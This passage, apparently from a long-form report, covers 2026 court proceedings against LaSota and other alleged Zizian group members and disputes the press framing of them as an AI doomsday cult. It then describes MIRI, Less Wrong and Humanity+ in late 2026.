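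In July 2026, Youngblut's lawyers in the Vermont case questioned the accuracy of law-enforcement accounts of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). On 28 September the court held its first hearing in more than a year. According to Keays (2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*), the judge was unhappy with how slowly the government was sharing its evidence, and set another hearing for 23 November.

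Police in Maryland arrested LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank in February 2025. All three face state charges of trespassing and of illegally possessing guns and drugs, and LaSota also faces a federal gun charge. In June 2026 a judge in the federal case granted a request to assess whether LaSota was fit for trial. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 12 November 2026) reported that LaSota would conduct her own defence. Her lawyers had earlier written that she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends are a cult.

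Reporters have often focused on AI when introducing the group. The known facts do not support the claim in *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree* (Cathell, 2026, *Washington Examiner*) that the group's single mission is to thwart the rise of AI. The dead include a landlord in dispute with his tenants, a couple estranged from their daughter and an agent who had stopped a car, and none of them worked on AI. The Associated Press lists veganism, animal rights and gender identity ahead of AI among the group's apparent concerns.

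The group's members met through the rationalist community, and LaSota's blog borrowed from Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, including the idea that a reputation for never giving in to threats can be useful. But nothing published so far shows that MIRI, CFAR or Less Wrong directed, funded or approved of anything the group is accused of, and the group had been openly hostile to them since 2019.

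Still, a community that encourages people to take strange arguments seriously and act on them may attract some who will act on terrible ones, and Brennan sees that danger too. One small group is too little evidence to tell whether this happens more often in this community than among other young people who leave home to join a cause.

### MIRI, Less Wrong and Humanity+ in late 2026

MIRI, which was founded to bring about superhuman AI sooner, now campaigns to prevent its development. It had largely given up persuading the public in 2013, but in January 2024 it announced that it would put communication and policy ahead of research, because its leaders no longer expected anyone to learn how to align a superintelligence in time. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and they want an international agreement to stop the development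 of superintelligence.

Less Wrong is still a public forum. The team that relaunched the site in 2017 and 2018 grew into Lightcone Infrastructure, a charity in Berkeley that runs the site and a conference centre. The site still publishes essays on reasoning, but AI has become its main subject. Researchers from the large AI companies post there alongside people who want those companies to stop.

Humanity+ has changed its purpose the least of the three, and still promotes longer lives and human enhancement. It plays little part in the argument over AI except through Goertzel, who wants to build AGI as much as he did in 2010. In 2026 the association was in the news mostly because of Jeffrey Epstein's gifts.
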